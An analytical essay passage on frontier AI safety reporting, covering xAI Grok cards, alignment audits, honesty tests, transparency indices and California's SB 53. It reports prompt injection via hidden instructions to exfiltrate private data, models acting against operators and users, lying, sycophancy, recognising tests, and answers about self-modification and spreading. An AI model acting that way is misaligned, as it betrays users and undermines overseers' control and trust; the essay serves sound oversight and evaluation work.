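Grok 4.20's worst results came from two tests of agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In AgentHarm, a user asks the model to do something plainly malicious, such as fraud or harassment. Grok 4 complied with 14% of these requests, and Grok 4.20 complied with 30%. In AgentDojo, the user's task is innocent, but an attacker has hidden instructions in the material the model works with, such as an instruction to send out private data. These attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4 and 33% against Grok 4.20.

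These figures may not be comparable. xAI credits Grok 4's low rates to safety instructions in the system prompt, so it apparently tested the model with those instructions in place. It tested Grok 4.1 with its production system prompt. By Grok 4.20, xAI had moved towards training refusals into the model, and it does not say whether these two tests included the system prompt. If they did not, part of the increase could come from the change in testing rather than from the model.

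The same card has better evidence from an automated alignment audit, which was new for xAI. In the audit, which xAI built on Anthropic's Petri 2.0, one AI system puts the model through detailed scenarios designed to bring out bad behaviour, and the tester counts how often it occurs. xAI ran the audit on three of its models, so the results are easier to compare.

| Behaviour in the audit | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
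|---|---|---|---|
| Helped with misuse in a chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Helped with misuse as an agent | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| Helped with misuse when the system prompt encouraged it | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| Acted against the user | 23% | 22% | 14% |
| Acted against xAI | 12% | 12% | 4% |
| Mentioned that it might be in a test | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Grok 4.20 was about as willing to help with misuse as Grok 4 in ordinary agent scenarios, but twice as willing when the system prompt encouraged it. xAI says this is a side effect of training the model to follow system prompts more closely. That training might also make the model more likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions, which would fit the AgentDojo result. But AgentDojo attacks come through tools, not the system prompt, so the audit isn't enough to confirm that explanation. The two sets of results suggest a real weakness against manipulation,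 but it is unclear whether Grok 4.20 was generally more harmful as an agent.

The audit also qualifies a claim in the Grok 4.1 card. In November 2025, xAI wrote there that the model refused "almost all harmful requests in chat mode", based on single requests. Under the audit's longer pressure, the model helped in a third of the chat scenarios. xAI itself published this result five months after the card.

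xAI also reported that, in rare cases, Grok 4.20 acted against its operator after seeing evidence of terrible harm, such as a plan to flood a village. When xAI asked what the model would do without any duties or constraints, its answers included modifying itself and spreading. xAI noted that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

xAI was much less frank about the agent tests. It left Grok 4's scores out of the table that contained the 30% and the 33%, though it printed them beside Grok 4.20's in the card's other tables. It also reused text. In the Grok 4.1 card, when the AgentHarm rate was 14%, xAI had written that the model "refuses most requests". It used the same words for 30%. A sentence crediting safety training with greatly improving resistance to attacks also stayed, even though the AgentDojo rate had gone from 5% to 33%.

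Another reused sentence is wrong. xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 did worse than humans on CloningScenarios, a test about planning genetic experiments. That was true of Grok 4.1, but the table in the new card gives Grok 4.20 67% and humans 60%. A reader who skips the table would wrongly conclude that the model was still below the human baseline on this dangerous-capability test.

### Three versions of the honesty test

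Grok's reported rate of lying on MASK fell from 43% to less than 1% in eleven months, but much of that fall may come from changes in xAI's testing.

The early cards used the original test, but not always the same instructions. Grok 4 Fast lied on 47% of the questions with reasoning and 63% without. xAI found that adding a few sentences to the system prompt, telling the model to answer truthfully, reduced the rate with reasoning to 21%. It usefully disclosed this result, but left the sentences out of the instructions it deployed and recommended that developers add something similar if their product depended on honesty.

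xAI wrote that training Grok 4.1 to be honest "drops the rate" at which it lies, but the table showed a rate of 49%, up from 43% for Grok 4. xAI made a similar claim about sycophancy, which rose from 7% to 19%. Both claims could be true if Grok 4.1 did even worse without the training, but xAI gave no figures for that version.

xAI then tested Grok 4.20 on a "modified version" of MASK without describing the changes. The model's 27% stands beside 43% for Grok 4, exactly the figure from the original test. xAI may have rerun the older model and got the same result, or it may have copied the old number, in which case the two scores come from different tests.

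The latest version, MASK-Rectified, no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is sensible, because a model that speaks as a fictional salesman isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. SpaceXAI explains the change and reports a rate of 0.67% for Grok 4.5. It does not report the rate for an older Grok model under the new rules, a single figure that would have shown how much of the improvement was real.

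### Outside testers

xAI has used outside testers since at least 2025 but has published almost nothing that they found. For Grok 4.20, xAI gave unnamed evaluators an early version of the model. Some tested the limits of its refusals, with a focus on catastrophic risks, and some looked for deception and scheming. The card has a paragraph on each exercise in its methods and no result from either. Google at least summarised what its testers found about Gemini 3 Pro.

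The Grok 4.6 card lists fourteen partners. One of them, Scale AI, tested whether the model refuses requests about radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused 97.9% of them. Most of the other partners measured coding, engineering or office work. To test hacking, SpaceXAI gave an unrestricted version of the model to "third-party evaluators" and says they "corroborated" its own results. It did not name the evaluators or publish their scores, so readers again can't check the most sensitive external test.

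LatchBio, a named tester, did publish results on biology, but only after the release. It gave the models 46 tasks that looked like ordinary research but hid the danger in data files or misleading file names, and a set of harmless tasks. According to SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the disguised tasks and completed 64.8% of the harmless ones. No other model in the comparison scored above 50% on both.

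SpaceXAI presented this as a success, and it was one compared with its rivals. But Grok 4.6 failed to refuse about four in ten of the disguised tasks, whereas on SpaceXAI's own tests it had refused 100% of dangerous requests about biology and chemistry. The difference is probably due to how well the tasks hide their purpose. A competent attacker would presumably hide it too, so LatchBio's result is more useful for judging the safeguards. However, failing to refuse doesn't mean the model gave effective help, and 46 tasks is a small sample.

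### Longer cards with fewer tests of agents

The Grok 4.5 card has 28 pages. SpaceXAI says the card's main purpose is "to detail the capabilities" of the model, and 14 pages cover coding, engineering, office work, AI research and search. Eight pages cover safety, which is the length of the whole Grok 4 card, though these pages have more white space.

Those eight pages have some material that the older cards lacked. On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known software flaws and build working attacks, Grok 4.5 scored 80.4% without safeguards. The best rival, Anthropic's Mythos 5, scored 83.8%. This shows that Grok was close to the most capable hacking models, which a CyBench score alone could not show. On another test, HackerBench, Grok 4.5 refused no harmless requests and helped with 7.8% of those it should have refused, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5.5 and 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8.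 However, SpaceXAI wrote the test and decided which borderline requests a model should refuse.

The Grok 4.6 card, at more than forty pages, goes further. It compares most safety results with those of Grok 4.5, including a rise from 1.5% to 3.9% in the rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests. It also begins with a list of changes since the card's first version, a clear improvement on August 2025, when xAI edited the Grok 4 card without announcing it. The list includes corrections to the HackerBench, self-harm and MASK results, but not the old values.

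Some corrections are missing from the list. Between the two cards, GPT-5.5's score on CyberGym rose from 73.7% to 81.8% and Grok 4.5's fell from 80.4% to 79.0%, which put GPT-5.5 ahead. The Grok 4.5 card also has the same pair of scores, 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 38.4% for Grok, under two unrelated tests. For one, a search test, SpaceXAI later reported about 85% for both models, so the original scores for that test were probably a copying mistake.

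SpaceXAI also measures how well its models can speed up AI development. Google treats this ability as a possible danger, but SpaceXAI presents it as a selling point, and the Grok 4.6 card reports the tests in its chapters on capabilities. On 29 tasks taken from SpaceXAI's own work on training models, Grok 4.6 scored 61.1%, ahead of every rival tested. SpaceXAI also told an early version to make the company's chat service run faster. In five hours the model tried 297 changes, three of which now run in the live product. This is unusually concrete evidence of AI systems improving AI systems, but the card sets no threshold for the ability and doesn't discuss its risks.

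Both cards omit the alignment audit, AgentHarm, AgentDojo and the persuasion game. HackerBench covers some harmful requests to agents, and the Grok 4.6 card adds a test of multi-turn attacks, 1.0% of which succeeded. Neither test replaces AgentDojo, which measures attacks hidden in the material an agent reads while working for an honest user. Axios reported that SpaceXAI was pitching Grok 4.5 more for coding and agentic work than as a consumer chatbot. A model used for such work constantly reads files and web pages that other people have written. The last published figure for how often hidden instructions could take over a Grok model is 33%, for Grok 4.20, so SpaceXAI's customers can't tell from the newer cards whether this has improved.

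## How outside reviewers scored the reports

Outside reviewers have given conflicting grades to the safety documents of Google, Meta and xAI. They disagreed most about xAI, which one review put near the bottom and another among the best. Much of the conflict arises because the reviewers measured different things, such as page count, topics covered, depth of treatment or the company's overall conduct.

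### Pages and detail

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, compared what seven developers had published about their leading models. It counted the pages on frontier risks and rated the level of detail in four areas. The table leaves out two Chinese developers, and its shares are calculated from the institute's page counts.

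| Model | Total pages | Frontier-risk pages | Share | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | AI research | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 122 | 36 | 30% | High | High | High | High |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 31.5 | 16 | 51% | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate to high | High |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 17 | 8 | 47% | Moderate | High | High | High |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 14.5 | 1 | 7% | Minimal | Minimal | No tests | No tests |
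| Grok 3 (xAI) | No card | None | None | No tests | No tests | No tests | No tests |

A long model card can contain very little about dangerous capabilities. Meta's card is almost as long as Google's but has an eighth as many pages on frontier risks. Anthropic's is about four times as long as OpenAI's, but a smaller share of its pages are about those risks.

Anthropic's 30% is partly due to how the institute sorted the pages. Google's eight pages include its tests for deception, but Anthropic's 36 exclude 29 pages of the Claude card that assess whether the model deceives people or hides its goals. The institute counted those pages separately as an "alignment assessment". Including them raises Anthropic's share to 65 of 122 pages, or 53%.

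The number of relevant pages is also a poor guide to detail. Google earned three "high" ratings with eight pages, and OpenAI earned one with sixteen. Google's card could be brief because the company had published some of its tests and described them in separate papers, one of them 45 pages long. The institute noted that Google had tested whether the model was able to deceive people, but not whether it was inclined to. Meta's page count is approximate because the institute got it by printing a web page.

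Google does better in this comparison than in the complaints of April 2025 because the institute reviewed a later version of the Gemini card. The 16 April version had no results on dangerous capabilities and would have scored about as badly as Meta's card, or worse. For xAI, the institute reviewed Grok 3 because Grok 4 had only just come out and its card wasn't published until weeks later.

A "high" rating means that a reader can learn a lot about the tests, not that the tests were good or the model was safe.

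### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) gave xAI a D and ranked it slightly ahead of Meta, even though xAI had published no model card for Grok 3 and Meta had published one for Llama 4 within days of its release. A company's overall grade averages six subjects, including governance and current harms, so a company can make up for a missing safety report with higher scores in other subjects.

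The newest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers nine companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators. Grades range from F (0) to A (4.0).

| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, July 2025 | C- (1.76) | D (1.06) | D (1.23) |
| Overall, July 2026 | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
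| Risk assessment, 2026 | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Safety framework, 2026 | C | C- | D |
| Information sharing, 2026 | B- | D+ | D |
| Model reviewed, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark | Grok 4.1 |

The grade for risk assessment comes closest to measuring the safety reports. It covers a developer's dangerous-capability tests, its methods for eliciting a model's capabilities, and its use of outside testers. Google tied with Anthropic and OpenAI for the best grade, though the reviewers found its model cards a little less detailed than the other two companies'. They credited Meta with running more tests than before but noted that it had none on manipulation. One reviewer saw "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, which had weak elicitation and no data on AI research. The reviewers also had evidence that xAI had not assigned Grok 4.1 a risk level under its own framework.

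None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the model under review. Such a trial, like the one by Panoplia Laboratories, compares people working with and without a model's help. Almost none of the companies had let an independent body check their safety evaluations. The reviewers also worried that some outside testers, including Google's, take payment from the developer.

The index has several weaknesses as a measure of safety reports. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't tell why Google got a C+ and not a B-, much as they can't check a Gemini model card that gives a verdict without a threshold. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell poor disclosure from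 poor practice.

The evidence on xAI was out of date as well. The Grok 4.20 card is dated 7 April 2026, eight weeks before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but the reviewers' evidence on dangerous capabilities came from the Grok 4.1 card. The newer card could have raised or lowered the grade, since it had a more thorough audit of the model's behaviour but much worse results on agents.

Some indicators have little to do with safety reports. The information-sharing grade depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's own survey, which Google and Meta did and xAI did not, and on whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

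### Points for covering a topic

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), has a stricter scoring rule, under which a developer gets one point or none for each item. CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition, applies this rule to Llama 4. Meta got 7 points for the first 27 items, which concern training data, computing power and energy.

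The scoring is literal. Meta received a point for disclosing its carbon emissions but none for energy use, because it had given the power of its chips in watts and not the total energy in megawatt-hours. Readers can still estimate the total from the card. Training took 7.38 million chip-hours at up to 700 watts per chip, which comes to at most about 5,200 megawatt-hours.

A rule like this leaves less room for a reviewer's personal judgment, but it gives a disclosure that falls just short the same score as no disclosure. It also gives points for disclosures that have no bearing on weapons. Meta could have gained most of the 20 points it missed by fully describing its training data and computing, without telling readers anything more about whether Llama 4 could help someone make a pathogen.

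*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) gave safety topics more weight and automated the scoring. Its program searches the web for public information about a model, including model cards and blog posts. Three language models then label the coverage of each topic "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label is used. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

xAI came out among the best in this review, with a score of about 80%, alongside Microsoft and Anthropic. A chart caption puts Meta at that level too, but not Google. Most smaller providers scored between 40% and 65%.

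The weights help explain these high scores. CBRN weapons account for 5% of the total and cyber risk for another 5%, so a provider could reach 90% without mentioning either. Manipulation and deception add 4% each, and no item covers AI research. The rest of the score covers subjects such as training data, intended uses, hallucinations and child safety. These matter to a hospital or school choosing a model, but they do not address the complaints critics made in 2025.

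Timing may explain why xAI scored so well with Mamirov and colleagues but so badly with the Future of Life Institute. The institute's 2025 comparison used Grok 3, which had no card, whereas Mamirov and colleagues discuss the documentation of Grok 4.1, which included many test results. They do not specify which Grok models xAI's 80% score covers, but a model with no card could hardly have scored that well.

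However, the institute's 2026 reviewers also looked at Grok 4.1 and still gave xAI a D- for risk assessment, so the difference must come largely from the method. The Grok 4.1 card reports a virology score of 61% next to the experts' 22%, which a program could fairly label "detailed". An expert who asks what xAI concluded from that score will find no threshold or overall verdict. The automated review can check hundreds of models with little effort for topics that developers have left out. The institute's reviewers are better placed to judge whether the tests were adequate, but it is harder to check how they reached their grades.

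### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* applies to single tests, not whole companies. It covers benchmarks on chemical and biological capabilities, and its developers consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. A report should give the following information about each test:

- **Relevance:** the danger that the test bears on, the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern, and a sample question with an answer.
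- **Construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, who or what marked the answers, and how far the markers agreed.
- **Elicitation:** the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and the techniques used to bring out its ability.
- **Performance:** average or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** who the human experts were, how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's. If there were none, the developer should explain why and offer another comparison.
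- **Interpretation:** the conclusion, the evidence that would have overturned it, predictions about future performance, the time allowed for studying the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

Reviewers can use the STREAM list as a grading rubric. A good grade means that the developer reported a test clearly. The grade does not show whether the test was good or whether the model is dangerous.

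The main argument for the STREAM standard is that model reports often look like scientific papers but omit the details scientists need to check each other's work. For o3, for example, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can't interpret the new scores unless OpenAI documents the change well. Medicine had a similar problem with clinical trials and adopted reporting guidelines called CONSORT. STREAM also warns of what can happen when the public depends on a manufacturer's own evidence, citing the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

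Developers write model reports quickly, with several teams working to a commercial deadline, so a checklist also helps them avoid leaving out something important by accident.

Google's card of 16 April 2025 meets none of these criteria because it does not name any chemical or biological tests. STREAM came out later, so Google could not have followed it, but most of the criteria cover basic facts about a test. The Grok 4 card does better, and the table informally applies eight of the criteria to it.

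| STREAM criterion | Grok 4 card, August 2025 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Results that would rule the danger in or out | No threshold connects the scores to the verdict | No |
| Model version | The API and web versions that customers were using | Yes |
| Safeguards during the test | Removed, but with no account of what that involved | Partly |
| Elicitation | Too little to explain why the web version did 11 points better on virology | No |
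| Model's scores | A percentage for each test | Yes |
| Human performance | Experts' scores on two tests; unclear whether the virology experts had the same questions | Partly |
| Conclusion tied to the evidence | "Low risk" with safeguards, but little evidence on the filters | Partly |
| Time to study the results before release | No dates for the tests | No |

xAI did best on the criteria that call for a plain fact, such as a score or a version. It did worst on those that connect the score to a decision. An automated review could easily miss this pattern, because every row of the table except the first and last has something that a program could label as information on the topic.

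The criteria on the number of questions and the uncertainty matter because these details can change what a result means. Grok 4's two virology scores, for example, differ by 11 points. If the test had 100 questions and the two runs were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points, so the gap could be chance. With 350 questions, the margin would be about 7 points, and the gap would need an explanation other than chance.

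Google's updated card of May 2025 would have met several more criteria than the April version, but not the criterion on which results would rule a danger in or out.

### Whether the results support the conclusions

Published AI test results usually omit some test conditions, even outside safety reports. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models, mostly on general benchmarks. For 96.5% of the model-benchmark pairs, at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing, such as the prompting settings. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Few results could be compared this way, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs.

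Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, made the more basic criticism in 2025 that AI companies' published evaluations did not show that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, or because safeguards prevent people from using them. AI companies relied on the first argument until the spring of 2025.

To support that argument, a developer needs a test that the model fails even after a serious attempt to make it succeed, and a reason to think that a model that fails the test couldn't help a real attacker. Many biology results don't meet the first requirement because the models outscore experts. Companies reply, reasonably, that an exam is not the same as laboratory work. But then the exam is no longer evidence of safety, however fully the company reports it, and the company needs a harder test that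 the model does fail.

By late summer 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all accepted that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. They now had to show that their safeguards blocked misuse and that attackers couldn't steal the models' weights. Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence on blocking misuse, though not a complete case. He found almost no information about Google's safeguards. He doubted xAI's claims because Grok answered direct questions about making sarin, a nerve agent. He acknowledged, however, that xAI might have made its filters narrow on purpose.

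xAI claimed that its security would prevent theft by a motivated attacker not backed by a state. Stein-Perlman called this "very implausible" and noted that xAI had given no justification. He believed Google's more modest claim, but thought the level of security it described was too low for such models.

This criticism also shows a limit of the reviews. STREAM grades how a developer reports what its model can do, and counting pages favors reports with more of the same material. When a company justifies release by pointing to its filters and security, even a long, careful chapter on virology scores covers only the model's capabilities, which is the part of the argument the company has already conceded.

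The companies' policies add to the problem, because a report can't apply a threshold that its developer never defined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The study checked whether a policy contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was, so even these low scores may be too high. However, nuclear power had decades to develop its practices, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 54%.

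### Reasons to publish less

Defenders of shorter reports can argue that publishing details of weapons tests is dangerous. STREAM accepts this and suggests that developers leave the hazardous details out of the public report and give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which would write a statement for the report. Readers would then know that someone outside the company had seen the details. This would also narrow the exception in the Seoul commitments, which lets each company decide alone what to withhold.

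Publishing a sample question about a pathogen could do harm, but publishing the number of questions, the number of attempts, the date of the test or the model version almost certainly couldn't. The cards omit these details, among others.

Commercial secrecy is another reason. Mamirov and colleagues point out that detailed documentation can reveal a developer's training methods, data sources and model design, and takes staff time that a company in a hurry would rather spend on the product. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold much of what the Stanford index asks for, such as the sources of licensed data, but a weaker reason to withhold details of dangerous-capability tests. A rival learns little about how to build Grok from the score at which xAI would have called it dangerous. It is harder to decide whether a developer should disclose the tools and prompts it uses to get the best out of its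 model, because the same techniques can improve a commercial product.

A third defence is that public detail matters less if governments see more. A body such as the UK AI Security Institute can test the model itself, possibly with the safeguards off, and can ask the developer about unpublished results, which readers of a model card cannot do. If such specialists have examined a model thoroughly, another twenty public pages may add little to safety.

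But this depends on governments getting access in time, and on the public being able to know that they did. In the case that started the complaints, the UK institute got Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did. Publishing details also lets people outside government find mistakes, as they did with Meta's CyberSecEval 2.

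## What lawmakers objected to and what the law now requires

In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google denied this but named some of its external testers for the first time. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring safety reports by the day of release. These laws prohibit a delay like Google's, but a developer could probably comply by describing its results in a few sentences, without giving scores.

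### The letter to Google DeepMind

On 29 August, PauseAI UK published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to DeepMind's chief executive. The group's volunteers had emailed their MPs asking them to sign. The list has since grown to 63 names, only 14 of them MPs. The others are 20 peers, two bishops and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories come from more than ten parties and include Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights.

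The signatories complained that Google had released the model without a safety report, published a "minimal" model card a month later, and refused to tell journalists whether government agencies took part in the testing. They also rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed "in every meaningful sense".

In their second complaint, the signatories conflated the minimal model card of 16 April with the fuller one of 28 April, and their letter did not mention the fuller card's results on dangerous capabilities. But they were right that neither version had any real detail about external testing.

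They asked Google to do three things:

- define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model;
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models;
- state for each release which government agencies and other outsiders tested the model, and when.

The dates in the last request matter as much as the names because they would show whether the testers finished in time to influence the release.

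Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report when the brakes fail. The comparison is unfair if Google had tested the model itself, as it said it had, but it fits the argument that the release was an experiment, because the public had no test results to consult.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company sent Fortune much the same statement. Google told TIME that UK AISI had received the model only after its public release on 25 March, though the statement alone could suggest that UK AISI had checked it before then.

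Google named three other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, as part of a "diverse group of external experts". TIME's article gives no dates for their work and does not describe what they tested or found.

PauseAI UK targeted Google even though Meta and xAI had published less. Its director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group was also worried about other companies but chose Google because DeepMind's headquarters were nearby, in London. Google's better record is a reason to criticise the others more, but it doesn't affect whether Google kept its own promises.

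### Did Google break the Seoul commitments?

PauseAI had already accused Google of violating the "spirit" of commitment I and of "explicitly" violating commitment VIII. An early version of its case, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, advertised a protest on 30 June.

Under commitment I, companies assess a model's risks before deploying it and consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". PauseAI argued that Google had violated the spirit of this commitment because the first report came almost a month after the release and did not mention external testing. That evidence is weak because the commitment covers testing rather than publication, and a company can test a model before release but publish the results later. The phrase "as appropriate" also lets the company decide when it needs outside results.

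Google's disclosure in August strengthened this charge. PauseAI had inferred a lack of early external testing from the missing documents, and Google now confirmed that government specialists in Britain, where DeepMind is based, had not seen the model before release. The three outside firms may still have started testing it before then.

Google could still reply that the institute received the model before deployment, if deployment means the final production launch and not the experimental release in March. The signatories asked for a definition because, without one, a company can give a model to hundreds of millions of people and still claim that the model has not been deployed.

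The charge under commitment VIII has better support. Companies promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. PauseAI's timeline shows that Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about the UK institute on 9 April, left external testing out of the 16 April model card, and mentioned unnamed "third party external testers" on 28 April. Its technical reports up to June added no names. Google answered in late August, 157 days after the release.

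Google has two defences. The commitment has no deadline, so a late explanation still meets it. It also refers to the company's process for assessing "their AI models" in general, which Google could arguably describe once instead of for every release. On that reading, the letter's third request goes beyond what Google had promised.

But these defences don't explain why Google didn't answer a direct question. Google partly repaired the breach with its answer in August, in which it showed who had been involved but said little about how they were involved.

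The missing deadline is also the main weakness in the wider complaint about lateness, because the letter's charge that Google did not keep its word depends on an expectation that the text of the promise does not state. Still, most people would take a promise to "publicly report" what a model can do to mean reporting in time to be useful to users, and Google could have announced a later deadline when it signed.

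Some critics think UK AISI's late access matters more than the late card. A card published three weeks after launch may still describe careful tests the developer ran beforehand, but an institute that first sees the model after launch cannot warn the developer in time, which is a large part of its purpose. The damage was probably limited here, since Google's own tests put the model below every critical level and Google could have added safeguards to a closed model later. The same delays would be much more dangerous with a model like Deep Think, for which Google could not rule out the critical level for weapons, or with an open-weight model.

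The letter had no legal force, and the signatories had little recourse under British law. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had said while campaigning in 2024 that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. TIME reports that by February 2025 the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI as it tried to move closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach.

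### How California came to require reports

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, one month after the letter. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

California's legislators made a complaint similar to the British one, but about the whole industry. The law's opening findings name no company, but state that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), adds that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth", which can make some models seem safer than others when they are not.

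The committee also cited a comparison with the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. A group of experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom had made the comparison. In his statement to the committee, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, emphasised published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers, but did not mention Google, Meta or xAI.

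One of the bill's three sponsoring organisations was the Secure AI Project, whose co-founder Thomas Woodside had criticised the Gemini card and doubted that Google would promptly publish fuller results.

In 2024, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill by Wiener that would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models and so could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 relies on disclosure, which the committee called a "very light-touch approach". Legislators weakened it further before passing it, dropping independent audits planned for 2030, reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the annual revenue at which the full duties apply from $100 million to $500 million.

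### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model has to publish basic facts about it, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Companies with revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Their report on each new or substantially modified model must summarise:

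- the assessments of catastrophic risk that the company made under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved";
- other steps the company took to fulfil its framework.

The report is due before or at the same time as deployment, and a model card counts if it contains this information. Deployment means making the model available to others for use, except when access is given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. Google could argue that this exception covers an experimental release, since it had described the aim as collecting feedback and improving the model. That argument might work for a small group of trusted testers, but hardly for Google's free users, most of whom presumably used the model for their own purposes.

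Requiring a safety report by launch day may lead developers to rush their tests or pull safety staff away from more important work. Some people would therefore prefer to require the report within a month of release. But developers choose their launch dates and can delay a launch if the report isn't ready.

Another objection is that public release is the wrong moment to focus on, because much of the danger comes from models that a company uses internally before launch. SB 53 separately requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The public can't see these summaries.

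SB 53 is stricter than the Seoul commitments about withholding information. A developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers should at least be able to tell that the company removed something, which the Seoul commitments do not guarantee.

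The committee acknowledged that the bill sets no particular standard for what companies disclose. SB 53 does not require them to disclose scores, human baselines, the safeguards or prompts used in a test, or the names of external testers. It covers the first and third of the five questions set out at the start fairly well, because companies must assess risks under their own frameworks and summarise the results. It partly covers the fifth and does not cover the second or fourth.

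### Would the 2025 cards have passed?

The Gemini card of 16 April 2025 and the Llama 4 card did not have to comply with SB 53 because both came before it. The table compares the cards with the law's main requirements as if it had applied to both models.

| SB 53 requirement | Gemini 2.5 Pro card, 16 April 2025 | Llama 4 card |
|---|---|---|
| Published by the day of deployment | No, 22 days late | Unclear; public within four days |
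| Summary of risk assessments | One bullet point on framework tests | A paragraph each on weapons and cyberattacks |
| Results | None | A verdict on cyberattacks, none on weapons |
| External testers' part | Not mentioned | Unnamed "subject-matter experts" |

Google's card would have failed the law's requirements on timing and results. The fuller card of 28 April would probably have met the requirement on results, but it came out even later. Meta's card comes closer to meeting the requirements, and its clearest failure is that it doesn't give a result on weapons.

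SB 53 requires "summaries" without defining them, so Meta might have met this requirement with one sentence saying that Llama 4 did not meaningfully help attackers make biological or chemical weapons. A biosecurity specialist could not have learned from that sentence that Llama 4 Maverick could outscore experts on laboratory questions.

The sentence would have had to be true, however. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A short verdict therefore carries more weight than before, because the attorney general can sue if the company's own results contradict it. Without the scores, outsiders would find it hard to spot a false verdict and would probably depend on an employee to report it. The whistleblower protections may therefore do more than the reporting rules to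 prevent false verdicts.

Llama 4 might not have been subject to these duties. Meta said training Scout and Maverick took 7.38 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the eight-bit arithmetic that developers use for some training. The upper limit for both models together is 7.38 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^15, or about 5 × 10^25 operations. That is about half the threshold, and in practice chips run well below their maximum. The total would be higher if it included Behemoth, the larger model that Meta used in training Maverick, but SB 53 does not address models used in this way.

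Google gave no figure for computing power in its April card, so readers can't tell from the card whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the threshold. California's legislators expected the definition to become outdated, so from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year.

The definition of catastrophic risk leaves another gap. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but only if the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades its developer's or user's control. A cyberattack by a human hacker who uses a model as an assistant does not clearly meet the second condition.

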